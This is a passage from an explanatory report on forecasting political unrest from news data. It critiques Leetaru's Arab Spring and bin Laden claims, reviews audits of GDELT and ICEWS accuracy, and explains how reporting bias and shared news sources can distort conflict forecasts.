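The two earlier Egyptian dips came in January 1991, when the United States was bombing Iraqi troops in Kuwait, and in March 2003, when it invaded Iraq. Neither had anything to do with Egyptian politics. A warning threshold of three standard deviations would have given a false alarm in 1991 and a correct one in 2011. The threshold would have to be much looser to flag the Tunisian uprising, and it would then also have flagged five earlier periods. Leetaru did not set a threshold in advance, so readers cannot tell which of these months count as warnings.

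The more serious problem is that Leetaru mostly started from countries that had revolted and looked back for a fall in tone. At best, this measures recall, but an official who sees the tone falling needs to know precision, meaning how often such a fall is followed by a revolt. Measuring that would require counting every sharp fall in every country, including those with no revolt afterward.

The charts cover five of more than 130 countries. If the others had as many three-deviation months as Egypt, there would have been about 260 alarms since 1979, far more than the number of revolutions. Egypt may be unusual, since Leetaru picked it for its revolt, but even if tone followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce about 70 alarms. The charts also omit Syria, Yemen and Bahrain, which had uprisings in early 2011. Saudi Arabia, the only peaceful country charted, is an easy case because a no-change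 baseline also predicts that a stable monarchy will remain stable.

Hindsight also affected the choice of dates. According to the captions on the GDELT Project's *Culturomics 2.0* page, the last point before each revolt covers 1–17 December 2010 for Tunisia, 1–24 January 2011 for Egypt and 1–15 February for Libya. These cutoffs sensibly keep most reports of the uprisings out of the scores, but only someone who knows when a revolt began can choose them. An analyst watching Egypt on 10 January would have had perhaps 45 articles for the month so far, and an average of so few articles can easily fluctuate.

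The long decline in tone that Leetaru found in all three countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ball (2011), in *Here is the political weather forecast*, reports that the tone of the whole archive had been worsening for thirty years. Some of the decline in Tunisia or Egypt may therefore have nothing to do with either country. Leetaru could have removed this effect by comparing each country with the rest of the world in the same month. That would probably also have made the dips of 1991 and 2003 smaller, since the wars in Iraq and Kuwait made news about the whole region more negative.

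The Egyptian result is still probably more than a coincidence. If the two lowest months had fallen at random among the 387 in the chart, the chance of one coming just before the revolution would be about one in 200. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Leetaru first used a supercomputer to search the full data for interesting patterns and then recreated them on a smaller scale. A search that broad will turn up some striking patterns by chance.

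It is less clear that the tone revealed anything new. Leetaru himself traced the fall in tone to the bombing of a Coptic church in Alexandria on New Year's Eve, which killed 21 people, and to the way the media linked it to the revolt in Tunisia. An attack alone does not seem to be enough, since the tone did not fall as far in November 1997, when gunmen killed about 60 people at Luxor. But anyone who followed the news in January 2011 knew about the bombing and about Tunisia. Techdirt's *Could Computers Predict Political Unrest Like They Predict The Weather?* (2011) argued within weeks that the system detected trouble at about the same time as an attentive reader would. A computer could still be useful if it did this for 130 countries at once, because few people can follow them all, but that would depend on the number of false alarms.

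### Bin Laden and the 200 kilometres

The paper's other famous result concerns Osama bin Laden, whom US forces killed in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad in May 2011. Leetaru collected the articles from January 1979 to April 2011 that mentioned bin Laden and counted the places they mentioned. About 49% of the articles mentioned a city in Pakistan. Islamabad and Peshawar were among the five non-Western cities that appeared most often, while Abbottabad appeared once. He concluded that bin Laden was most likely to be in northern Pakistan, within 200 km of those two cities.

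A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. Such circles around Islamabad and Peshawar contain tens of millions of people. They exclude Karachi, Quetta, Lahore and most of Afghanistan, so the estimate narrows the search. But they include much of Pakistan's tribal areas, where many commentators already thought bin Laden was hiding, and Tora Bora in eastern Afghanistan, where US forces had looked for him in 2001. Weird Things' *why computers can't predict revolutions* (2011) argued that the result merely repeated this speculation.

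Descriptions of the area also vary. Leetaru's abstract gives a 200 km radius, but his conclusion describes a "200km.–wide swath", which would cover a quarter of the area if it were a circle. The press release put the centre at Abbottabad, which the method had not identified.

The count measures what journalists wrote about, not where bin Laden was. Officials and foreign reporters in Islamabad, Pakistan's capital, would have discussed him wherever he was living. Leetaru treated a share of news coverage as a probability when he said that bin Laden was nearly twice as likely to be in Pakistan as in Afghanistan. He admitted that the result was "far from a definitive lock". Testing the method would require trying it on many other fugitives, including those whom the press looked for in the wrong country.

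### The weather forecast comparison

Leetaru's claims in interviews and in the body of his paper were often more modest than his abstract. He told New Atlas that the paper was a "road map for future research" and not a magic bullet. In the paper, he wrote that the negative turn in news tone would not have shown that Egypt's government would fall, only that unrest had become more likely. He told Ball that he doubted anyone would ever predict a particular riot at a particular time. He thought the method's value was in warning of changing moods and "increased vulnerability to a sudden shock".

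Researchers who commented at the time gave the paper some support. Ball's *Nature* report, *News Mining Might Have Predicted Arab Spring*, quotes the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, who welcomed the paper because his field had neglected early warning. But he added that it is much easier to find early signs "when you know where to look". Dirk Helbing, who models social systems, compared revolts to traffic jams. A model can show that traffic is dense enough for a jam, even though it may be impossible to predict which braking car will start it. He also worried that governments would use such warnings to police dissatisfied people instead of improving their lives.

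Leetaru compared his work to a weather forecast. In a remark that TOP500's *Can Supercomputers Predict the Future?* repeated in 2013, he said that a 70% chance of rain means it may stay dry but an umbrella is probably worth taking. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects certainty, but people trust weather forecasts because they can check them. Over many days with a 70% forecast, it should rain on about seven in ten. *Culturomics 2.0* gave no probabilities and covered too few cases for such a check. TOP500 correctly pointed out that forecasters normally test their models on past events, but a proper test must also include times when nothing happened.

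The press coverage was enormous, and much of it made clear that the forecasts came after the fact, but such qualifications later became rarer. In a 2014 interview, *The possibility of global data sets*, Leetaru said the paper had shown that tone could give "pretty powerful forecasts of country collapse". He said he had created GDELT because he also wanted to forecast protests and other violence, and no existing dataset listed such events for the whole world. The same year he told Vice that forecasting was "the Holy Grail", and that many signals in the themes and emotions of the news come before a collapse. His example, again described after the event, was pro-Russian talk in Crimea, which had appeared in GDELT during the protests in Kyiv, well before the Russian invasion. He also conceded that GDELT had trouble with sarcasm and slanted reporting, and said that the data could only be used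 to suggest where to look.

GDELT Project still summarises the 2011 work with the statement that its data "are used to forecast the Arab Spring, pinpoint Bin Laden's location".

In August 2014, the GDELT Project's *Towards Psychohistory* made the most ambitious claim, that world history, at least as it appears in the news, is "highly cyclic and predictable". The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional science of predicting the future of whole societies. Leetaru reached his conclusion by taking about 60 days of GDELT data for one country, searching for periods elsewhere with a similar curve, and looking at what came next.

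Gelman (2014), in *"Psychohistory" and the hype paradox*, published a critique by his fellow statistician Lee Wilkinson. Wilkinson compared the method to picking stocks from the shape of their price charts, where similar curves can have different causes. He also objected to filtering the matches with the usual 5% test of statistical significance. With about 13,000 possible starting days since 1979 and 200 countries, there are 2.6 million 60-day periods, and about 130,000 would pass the test even if they were all noise. Another reader noted that correlation ignores scale, so a small rise in news about Chad can match a huge rise in news about Egypt.

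Gelman thought the grand claims "gotta be bogus" but still had positive feelings about the effort, because people have to start somewhere. One of his readers suggested that a better test would use data up to 2000 to predict later events, and the history of other countries to predict each country in turn. Leetaru had run classification tests in his 2013 dissertation, which a later section covers.

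## How accurate the event databases are

Unlike Leetaru's 2011 charts, which depended on the wording of articles, forecasts made with GDELT or ICEWS depend on counts of events. Forecasters therefore need to know how many of the recorded events really happened, how often the software recorded the same event twice, and how often it assigned an event to the wrong place.

Researchers have checked the accuracy of event databases in two ways. Some read the article behind a record to see whether it describes the event. Others compare the database's counts with a list that people compiled separately. The two can match poorly for reasons other than error, such as drawing on different newspapers or defining a protest differently.

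### A program against three students

King and Lowe published the first independent test of a coding program in *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data* (2003). They tested the VRA Reader, a commercial program that extended the ideas of KEDS. It used the first sentence of each Reuters report to sort the event into one of 157 categories.

The test was difficult because the most interesting events were rare. Among 45,000 events that the program had coded from news about the former Yugoslavia, 10,605 were neutral comments, 35 were threats of military attack and four were apologies. A reader checking a random sample would have needed to read about 1,300 events to find one threat. King and Lowe instead took up to five sentences from each category the program had assigned and added 25 it had failed to code, for a total of 711. Eight graduate students then checked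 each other's work until they agreed on the right code for every sentence.

A sample chosen by the program's own labels needs a correction to give the right recall. Suppose a program labels 10,000 sentences as comments and 40 as threats. Readers check some of each and find that 80% of the "threats" are real and that 1% of the "comments" are actually threats. The program then found 32 of the 32 + 100 = 132 real threats, so its recall for threats is only 24%, although its precision is 80%. King and Lowe used Bayes's theorem to calculate recall from their samples in this way.

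Three undergraduates coded the same 711 sentences, and King and Lowe scored them against the agreed answers.

| Task | Program | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Right category out of 157, all categories weighted equally | 26% | 32%, 23%, 26% |
| Right broad category, all weighted equally | 55% | 55%, 39%, 48% |
| Right category out of 157, weighted by how common each is | 52% | 48%, 35%, 42% |
| Right broad category, weighted by how common each is | 65% | 70%, 53%, 64% |
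| Found an event when there was one | 93% | 94%, 80%, 90% |
| Recognised that there was no event | 23% | 100%, 97%, 92% |

The program was about as good as the students at choosing a category, and it made similar mistakes. Both tended to rate the most hostile events as slightly less hostile than they were. But when a sentence described no event, the program usually recorded one anyway (last row).

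This did little harm to the overall score because, judging by the published totals, only about one sentence in nine was empty. It would probably matter much more for GDELT, which also codes the background paragraphs. The test was also easier than real coding because King and Lowe assumed that the program had identified the actors correctly and scored only the type of event.

The students' scores show that human coding is a weak standard too. Schrodt and Yonamine complain that sceptics usually attack machine coding by pointing to one badly coded sentence, although every event dataset has many, whether people or machines coded it. According to *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2022), the Cline Center at the University of Illinois has criticised auditors for often treating human codes as correct without testing them.

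### GDELT and ICEWS side by side

In 2013, soon after GDELT's release, Michael Ward of Duke University and five colleagues compared how it and ICEWS recorded protests in Egypt and Turkey and fighting in Syria during 2011 and 2012. Ward wrote in Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* that GDELT overstated the number of events "by a substantial margin", while ICEWS missed some. Human coders had judged ICEWS to be about 75% accurate. Ward gave no such figure for GDELT, which was still a test version, but he reported many false positives. He was more impressed by GDELT's location data.

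The number of news stories grew over time in both databases, but the number of events stayed fairly stable in ICEWS and grew exponentially in GDELT.

Beieler (2013), in *Noise in GDELT*, looked for the source of the false positives in the same three countries. Beieler, one of GDELT's developers, told new users that the data were messy. He suspected that the false positives came from coding full articles. A report from Syria might say near the end that more than 10,000 people had died in recent months, and the software could record new fighting each time that sentence appeared.

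GDELT marks whether each event comes from an article's opening paragraph, so users can drop events from later paragraphs. Beieler found that dropping them lost little geographical coverage, because events from opening and later paragraphs were in much the same places. But a small event may be mentioned only in a later paragraph, so he advised users to keep everything if they worried more about missing events than about false ones.

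### Protests in Latin America

In the most influential audit, published in *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) first tested whether databases that code the same kind of event agree with each other. They compared daily protest counts from GDELT and ICEWS with the Gold Standard Report, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation had compiled by hand since 2011 from local and international news in Latin America.

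The average correlation across Latin America was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, which means that one series accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. GDELT and ICEWS correlated slightly better with each other, at 0.317. The audit also compared them with SPEED, a global dataset from the University of Illinois that combines software with human coders. GDELT and SPEED both recorded a protest on the same day in 17.2% of cases, and ICEWS and SPEED in 10.3%.

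Some of this disagreement arises because MITRE's coders were looking for local unrest, while ICEWS began as a record of dealings between governments and other major actors. Agreement was higher when Wang and colleagues counted events by week or month instead of by day. It was also higher when protest surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and in countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil.

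This probably explains why other comparisons look much better. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) lists several. Ward's team found a correlation of 0.84 between GDELT and ICEWS for daily protest counts in Egypt, but Egypt was in upheaval and the world's press was watching. Another team found a correlation of 0.80 between GDELT and a hand-coded record of protests reported in the *New York Times*.

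Wang and colleagues then checked whether the events were real by following the source links for every protest record up to 2 July 2014. GDELT has attached these links to most records since April 2013.

| Step | Records left | Share of working links |
|---|---|---|
| All protest records | 431,549 | |
| Link worked and gave text | 344,481 | 100% |
| Text probably about a protest at the reported time, duplicates removed | 113,932 | 33% |
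| Classified as an actual protest (49.5% of the previous step) | about 56,400 | about 16% |

In the final sorting step, a machine-learning program removed articles about planned protests and about things that were not protests. Its result of 49.5% roughly matched the result when people coded 1,000 records by hand.

The article concludes that 21% of GDELT's working links pointed to a true protest, but its other figures multiply to about 16%, and it does not explain the difference. Northeastern University announced the 21% as the share of GDELT's reported events that referred to real protests. That share must be higher, because some of the discarded records did refer to real protests and merely repeated other records.

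ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its events that passed the keyword filter were actual protests, close to the 75% that Ward had reported three years earlier. Duplicates made up less than 20% of its records. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on the other 19 CAMEO categories and found similar problems in both databases.

### Later audits of GDELT

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to list the largest protests in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2020. They found 379,747 protest events in GDELT and drew 1,000 at random. Four coders read every available article about each one, using the Internet Archive when a page had disappeared. They could confirm only 448. The other 552 were not protests, had happened in another place or at another time, or had not happened at all. The share of all 379,747 events that were real protests, correctly recorded,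 is probably within about three percentage points of 45%.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a program to remove the false records. GDELT's own fields, such as tone, location and number of articles, were not enough, so they downloaded the articles and counted protest words in them. In tests, 74% of the events this version kept were real.

They applied it to the larger events and kept only those with at least 11 articles. People checked the 6,190 events that remained and confirmed 3,564, or 58%. Heavy coverage is therefore not a reliable sign that a record is right, which matters when forecasters filter GDELT by number of mentions.

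Many records are also incomplete. *Raining on the Parade* (Weller and McCubbins, 2014) found that only 39% of GDELT's records named both the actor and the target. Some gaps are legitimate, as with the students' roadblock in Kano.

*Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) cites the most recent figures, from a statistical assessment that found the event database about 55% accurate across the main fields, with about 20% of records redundant. These audits cover different countries, years and fields, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they all suggest that around half of GDELT's records are correct.

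### How one kidnapping became 151

In 2014 the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight mistakenly treated GDELT's records as events. After the armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria, on 14 April, the site published an article by Mona Chalabi arguing that kidnapping in Nigeria was getting worse. A week later it published a map of where the kidnapping happened. The GDELT Project recommended the first article as a "great timeline analysis" in *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014).

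The first article counted 2,285 kidnappings in Nigeria in four months, including 151 on the day of the Chibok abduction. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* points out that nearly all the coverage of that day concerned a single event. Reporters described the abduction in many ways, and GDELT kept the differing accounts as separate records.

The trend was also implausible. Rebels in the Niger Delta had kidnapped people far more often in the 2000s than Boko Haram did, yet the chart showed much lower daily figures for those years. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked with the GDELT team, explained on Twitter that the number of news stories has grown exponentially, so recorded kidnappings would have increased even if actual kidnappings had not.

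The map also showed a misleading cluster of kidnappings in Kaduna state, far from Chibok. When a report names no place within Nigeria, GDELT puts the event at the country's central point, which is in Kaduna. GDELT's files include a code that shows whether a location is a city or only a country, so a careful mapmaker could have left these records out.

In a long correction, reprinted in Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014), FiveThirtyEight conceded that GDELT is a collection of media reports, that the article should not have shown changes over time without adjusting for the volume of news, and that GDELT does not always remove duplicates. In *One of the things social media is good for* (2014), the statistician Thomas Lumley summarised Simpson's criticism as the point that putting data on a map does not make them true.

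### Dividing by the volume of news

The usual way to correct for growing coverage is to use shares of all records instead of counts. *When plotting data ask yourself* (The Functional Art, 2014) compares this to adjusting salaries for inflation. Suppose GDELT has 100,000 records for one month, 20 of them kidnappings in Nigeria, and a million records for the same month ten years later, 200 of them kidnappings in Nigeria. The count rises tenfold, which looks like a crisis, but the share stays at 0.02%.

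Chalabi made this adjustment in an update to her first article, using GDELT's daily total for the whole world. OpenNews objected that the result revealed a lot about international news coverage and very little about kidnapping. GDELT has 151 records for one event on the day of the Chibok abduction, and dividing them by the world total still leaves a large spike. A crisis elsewhere can also lower Nigeria's share, even if the number of kidnappings stays the same, because it adds records to the total.

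Dividing by the total for the same country is usually better. *Machine coded events data and hand-coded data* (2014) does this for protests in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates during the Arab Spring. Egypt's protest share rose around its own major protests but not when Tunisia's president fled, even though the news covered the Tunisian revolt heavily. The Emirates, which had very little unrest, showed no comparable pattern.

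The same post compares GDELT with the hand-coded Social Conflict in Africa Database. In North Africa, GDELT tended to record more protests when more people took part. A reader noted in the comments that the Africa database relies on Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press, so the match between the two datasets shows that the software codes such reports reasonably well but doesn't show that the reports are complete. The Arab Spring is also among the most heavily reported episodes of recent decades. The post recommends GDELT only to researchers who do not need the true number of events.

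Even dividing event counts by a country's own total number of records does not correct for a change in the kind of news collected. If GDELT adds ten Nigerian newspapers that report more crime than foreign agencies do, kidnapping's share of Nigerian records will rise without any increase in kidnappings. Users can correct for this only if they know when GDELT added the newspapers.

### Sources that outsiders cannot check

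Wang and colleagues wrote that GDELT's operators had not been entirely transparent about how they expanded its sources, which makes it hard to interpret a spike in its data at a particular time. ICEWS kept a more consistent set of sources.

Weller and McCubbins found that the documentation did not identify the sources for each year. When they asked to see the articles, Leetaru replied that the licensing terms were "quite tight" and that he could not share them. Commenters on their post defended him, since news agencies rarely allow anyone to redistribute their archives. Records from before April 2013 generally have no link to an article, so neither Wang and colleagues nor Hoffmann and colleagues could audit the first 34 years of the database, the years a forecaster would most want for training a model.

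The rights to the archive also divided GDELT's developers. Three of the four main developers, Beieler, Schrodt and Patrick Brandt of the University of Texas at Dallas, ended their involvement in January 2014 for reasons that were never fully made public. According to the supplement to the *Science* article, quoted in *Public debate in the media matters* (Koch, Moise and colleagues, 2020), one of the main developers may have used copyrighted material that the Cline Center had bought to build SPEED. One of those involved would only say that it was "a touchy subject". Wang and colleagues knew of no lawsuit, and GDELT soon returned to the web, but they reported that the dispute had made it harder for researchers to publish work based on the data.

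Even records with links become harder to check as pages disappear. In October 2026 Klimin tried to download 577,221 English-language articles that GDELT had processed between 2020 and 2025. After he removed failed downloads, duplicates and unsuitable pages, 34% remained. The share rose from 27% for 2020 to 43% for 2025.

Klimin used these articles to test whether an outsider could recreate GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph from the public documentation. His tone scores differed from GDELT's by an average of 1.79 points, on a scale where most articles fall between −10 and 10. The average difference was still 1.47 for articles where he could be more confident that he had the same text as GDELT. For organisations, his agreement score was 0.42, where 1 means a perfect match. He measured agreement with GDELT rather than accuracy, so some of the differences may be his program's mistakes. But anyone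 who scores a separate collection of articles for a tone-based forecast will get somewhat different results from GDELT's.

### When the errors average out

Despite these error rates, event counts can be useful for forecasting. King and Lowe defended their program's false events by arguing that if such events occur at random, unrelated to anything a researcher is measuring, they add noise to the results without biasing them. A program can also code millions of reports, which makes up for much of the noise.

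Suppose a country has 100 protest records in a typical month, 45 real and 55 false. If real protests double, the total rises to 145. The recorded increase is 45% instead of 100%, but it still stands out, because chance alone would move a count of 100 by only about ten in either direction. In a country with four records a month, two of them real, a doubling adds two records, and chance alone often moves a count of four by that much. The argument is therefore much stronger for a large country over a month than for a small country or a single grid cell.

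Averaging over time helps for the same reason. The daily correlation between GDELT and the Gold Standard Report is 0.222. If GDELT's errors were independent from one day to the next and the real level of protest stayed constant within each month, monthly averages would correlate at about 0.78. Protest levels vary within a month and the hand-coded standard has errors too, so the true improvement is presumably smaller. Wang and colleagues did find higher correlations when they moved from days to weeks and months.

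Some of the errors in event databases are systematic. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that GDELT's false positives were not, because their first program detected no pattern in them, and that comparisons between places and periods could therefore be reliable even though the counts were wrong. But a program trained on at most 1,000 examples can easily miss a pattern, and they found one themselves. GDELT had assigned many protests in Hong Kong to the United Kingdom, its former ruler. Hong Kong had enormous protests in 2019, so this error would have raised the British count for that year. The errors caused by Beieler's background sentences are not random either, since reporters add a running death toll only once a war has begun.

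A forecaster can also tolerate some systematic error, because even a false record can be a useful warning sign. Schrodt's argument for keeping duplicates is an example of this reasoning. A member of Ward's research group, commenting on Weller and McCubbins's post, thought that GDELT was useful for global forecasting models but became less reliable as questions became more specific. Systematic error is tolerable as long as the link between the records and later violence stays the same. If GDELT adds a thousand websites, the extra records may raise the forecasts of a model trained on the older, lower counts, even if tension has not risen.

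The errors matter most when GDELT's counts are the outcome being forecast, because a model could then score well by predicting which countries journalists will write about next month.

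## Violence that the news does not report

A program that coded every article perfectly would still miss an attack that no journalist wrote about. Most audits of GDELT compare its records with the articles behind them, which tests what political scientists call internal validity. External validity is how well the records match what happened on the ground. In *Human Rights Violations in Space*, Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues (2021) call internal validation alone "a pyrrhic victory" if the text is itself inaccurate or incomplete.

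*Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (2023) cites a large body of research that finds systematic patterns in the events missing from news-based datasets. Such gaps do more harm than random ones would. To measure this reporting bias, researchers need a record of the same violence from a source other than journalists, and few such records exist.

### Afghanistan in military files and in the news

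American and allied troops in Afghanistan logged incidents in a database called SIGACTS ("Significant Activities"), which WikiLeaks later published. The troops took locations from GPS and had little reason to distort their reports, since they were not writing for the public. Nils Weidmann, a political scientist at the University of Konstanz, compared this log with events that UCDP had coded from international news. He matched 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and Coalition forces in 2008 and 2009, and described the results on the politics site Good Authority.

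The news-based data and the military log agreed on the number of casualties in about half the cases. Where they differed, the news figure was not systematically higher or lower. Locations were less reliable, since only about half of the news-based events lay within 15 km of the place recorded in the log. The location error grew with distance from densely populated areas. It was smaller for roadside bombs than for shootings, probably because more people see the aftermath of a bomb.

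Location errors matter for forecasts by grid cell. If every location were wrong by 15 km in a random direction, about a third of events would be placed in a neighbouring 55 km cell. Half of the Afghan errors were larger than 15 km.

The matched clashes had all reached the news. To study attacks that had not, Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared military records of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with international news reports. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported. This raised doubts about Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach's earlier conclusion that phones help armed groups organise, which they had based on finding more violence in the parts of Africa with phone coverage. Phone coverage also seemed to increase violence in the Afghan news data, but it had no effect in the military data.

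Weidmann also proposed a test that needs no military log. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without a phone signal, but one that kills a single person may go unreported where there is no signal. If phones only improve reporting, their apparent effect should shrink as the analysis moves from small attacks to large ones. He found this pattern in the African data. In the published article, Weidmann (2016), he cautiously concludes that the effect is "partly due to higher reporting rates".

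Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) defended their result in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data*. According to Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Hollenbach and Pierskalla found that the effect stayed stable as they restricted the analysis to deadlier events. They also added simulated attacks to areas without phone coverage to stand in for unreported ones. Phone coverage was still associated with more violence when they assumed that 25% of the events in those areas were missing. Their defence depends on that assumption, and checking it would require an independent log of African wars like the one for Afghanistan.

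### Local comparisons in GDELT and Colombia

Software can add geographic errors to those of the press. Hammond and Weidmann (2014), in *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, compared GDELT with two hand-coded conflict datasets at the subnational level. They called the overall correlation "mediocre" and found major geographic bias at the local level. They advised researchers who study local violence to wait for a more reliable way of assigning locations. Since hand-coded datasets also rely heavily on the news, the comparison mainly shows the bias that GDELT's software adds and reveals little about violence that all three datasets miss.

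Stundal and colleagues used a more independent standard, the records of the Colombian research centre CINEP. It has documented the country's conflict for over 40 years, using national and regional newspapers, victims' testimony, and reports by the government and other organisations. Stundal and colleagues compared CINEP's records of violence against civilians by the FARC, a rebel group, with UCDP's human-coded events and ICEWS's machine-coded ones. They checked whether each source recorded at least one such event in each of 1,116 municipalities from 2002 to 2009.

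UCDP agreed with CINEP in 78.5% of municipalities, and ICEWS agreed with CINEP in 73.4%. These figures include municipalities where neither source recorded anything, which raises the agreement rate. Both datasets scored between 0.2 and 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Both missed events, especially in the west and south.

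Stundal and colleagues found only mixed evidence that UCDP and ICEWS missed events because of distance. Population and the ruggedness of the terrain explained which events the datasets missed, but distance from Bogotá did not. In a small check of five municipalities far from the capital and five near it, both datasets did slightly better in the distant ones. The study also found little reason to prefer human coding for these events. The machine-coded ICEWS drew on more news sources and caught more events, while the human-coded UCDP located the events it caught more accurately.

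The Colombian test is lenient in that it treats a municipality with one attack in eight years the same as one with fifty. Agreement would probably be worse on the monthly counts that some forecasters need.

### Why some violence goes unreported

*How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets* (Demarest and Langer, 2019) reviews studies showing that the press is more likely to report protests that are large or violent, involve prominent people, or have organisers with professional press staff. Most of this research concerns Western countries. In civil wars, the fighting is often far from the capital, and damaged roads and phone lines make it harder to cover.

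Events without deaths are especially easy to miss. According to Öberg's *Measurement Sophistry* (2025), Croicu and Eck's *Reporting of Non-Fatal Conflict Events* compared ACLED with records kept by the peacekeeping mission in Darfur and found no overlap in troop movements. Öberg directs UCDP, ACLED's main rival, but the finding still matters to forecasters. Before a first outbreak nobody has died, so any warning has to come from events such as troop movements, threats and arrests.

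Communications also affect the quality of the reports that do appear. UCDP's coders record how precisely the reports date each event. Among the African events of 2008 to 2010, the estimated chance that the reports gave the exact day was 77% when the nearest internet connection was 10 km away by road and 73% when it was 100 km away. This small difference comes largely from the kind of witness a journalist can reach. In 1992 and 1993, before the web had reached most of Africa, governments and rebel groups together supplied 68% of the reports and eyewitnesses 16%. By 2008 to 2010, governments and rebel groups supplied about 41%, as did eyewitnesses. Far from an internet connection, journalists still depended mostly on the warring parties. These figures describe only events that UCDP recorded, so communications could have a larger effect on whether an event is reported at all.

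Censorship and danger reduce coverage in ways that are harder to measure. Razakason and colleagues describe a comparison of newspapers, human rights groups and eyewitness interviews for Guatemala from 1977 to 1995. The newspapers concentrated on the cities and under-reported rural killings, partly because of state censorship. Human rights groups emphasised events with many deaths, and the interviews mainly covered rural violence. In Mexico, journalists often leave out the names of armed groups because naming them can get a reporter killed, so a coder cannot tell who did the killing.

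International attention also moves between countries. Demarest and Langer cite research on Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay, in which international newspapers reported far fewer protests than national ones. The gap differed between the three countries, partly because the international press was more interested in some than in others. A war can therefore seem to worsen when correspondents arrive and to calm down when they leave to cover another war.

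Relying on English-language and international sources widens these gaps. Studies that Demarest and Langer review found more incidents in Pakistan's national newspapers than in datasets built from Factiva, a commercial news archive. In Nigeria, international sources under-reported conflict, especially protests, and changed where in the country it appeared to occur. In Indonesia, district newspapers recorded more violent incidents than provincial ones.

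Independent records also have biases. Gibilisco and Steinberg's *Strategic Reporting* uses a formal model to study when a government will admit to killing civilians, given that a non-governmental organisation might investigate. An official list of killings therefore depends partly on what the government expects others to find out.

### How the choice of sources changes the picture

Clionadh Raleigh, who created ACLED, compared it with UCDP, GDELT and ICEWS in a 2023 article with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke. They argued that narrow definitions and a reliance on international media cause datasets to miss violence. For instance, they showed that a map of violence in Syria in 2017 based on traditional media looks very different once reports from local partners and social media are added. Because they used their own dataset as the standard, the comparison can show that the datasets differ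 but not which is most accurate.

Öberg replied that UCDP had used nearly all of the same Syrian sources. He also objected to the article's leading example, Mexico in 2021, where ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and the article credited UCDP with only 28. The figure of 28 covers only one of UCDP's categories of violence. Across the relevant categories, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as unknown. ACLED's total for all deaths works out at about 8,300. UCDP's total is more than twice that, but it identified far fewer of the dead as civilians.

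Some of the differences between datasets come from their definitions, not from the news. In the Philippines in 2020, ACLED counted about 1,500 deaths and UCDP 374, because ACLED included killings in the campaign against drug suspects. Öberg points out that a dataset limited to organised armed conflict is meant to exclude these. *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (Öberg and Yilmaz, 2025) also examines what causes the differences. The choice of dataset can determine whether a forecast counts as a false alarm, as with the Lesotho warning of 2014.

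### A false trend in steady violence

Suppose that for four years a region has 100 threats in the first half of each year and 50 attacks in the second half. The only change in that time is that new phone masts let reporters hear about more of these events.

| Year | Share reported | Threats that happened | Threats recorded | Attacks that happened | Attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
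| 2 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 80% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

A model fitted to the first three years would estimate one attack for every two recorded threats. In the middle of year 4, 80 recorded threats would produce a forecast of 40 attacks. The outcome dataset relies on the same reporters, so it would also record 40. The forecast would look perfect and beat the no-change baseline of 30, but the level of violence would not have changed, and the model would have predicted only the effect of phone masts on reporting.

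The mistake is more dangerous when reporting declines. If rebels drive out the reporters in year 5 and the share of attacks reported falls back to 20%, the model forecasts 10 attacks and the dataset records 10. The model scores perfectly again, but officials think violence is falling in a region that has become harder to observe.

Testing the model out of sample does not reveal this problem, because the later data have the same bias. The usual correction for growing news volume is to divide the threats by all news records for the region. This would remove the false rise from the predictor but leave it in the recorded attacks.

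### When predictor and outcome share their sources

Real forecasting systems do share sources in this way. Stundal and colleagues note that UCDP and ICEWS use many of the same news sources. Öberg lists the 22 sources that have been among UCDP's ten most used in at least one year since 2018. Thirteen are news organisations or services that collect news, eight are conflict monitoring organisations and one is a defence ministry. The 13 include Agence France-Presse, Xinhua and BBC Monitoring, which also feed GDELT.

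The overlap can raise a model's score even when reporting stays constant over time. Countries with many reporters will have more recorded threats and deaths than equally violent countries with few, so a model can rank countries well partly by learning where the press works. Weidmann's Afghan result shows that the distortion can be large enough to produce an apparent effect that is absent from the military log. That result concerns local phone coverage and attacks, however, and none of these studies measures how much a shared source adds to the AUC of a national forecast.

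The problem is probably smaller for higher thresholds of violence and for whole countries. The press is less likely to miss a month with hundreds of deaths than a month with one, and a misplaced village usually still lies in the right country. The problem is probably worst for onsets defined by a single death, because a new local newspaper can make an outbreak appear in the data. UCDP also draws on monitoring organisations, which makes its outcomes somewhat less dependent on the press. However, according to its coding manual, UCDP puts consistency across the world above a complete picture of any one conflict, so gaps will remain.

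### What researchers have tried

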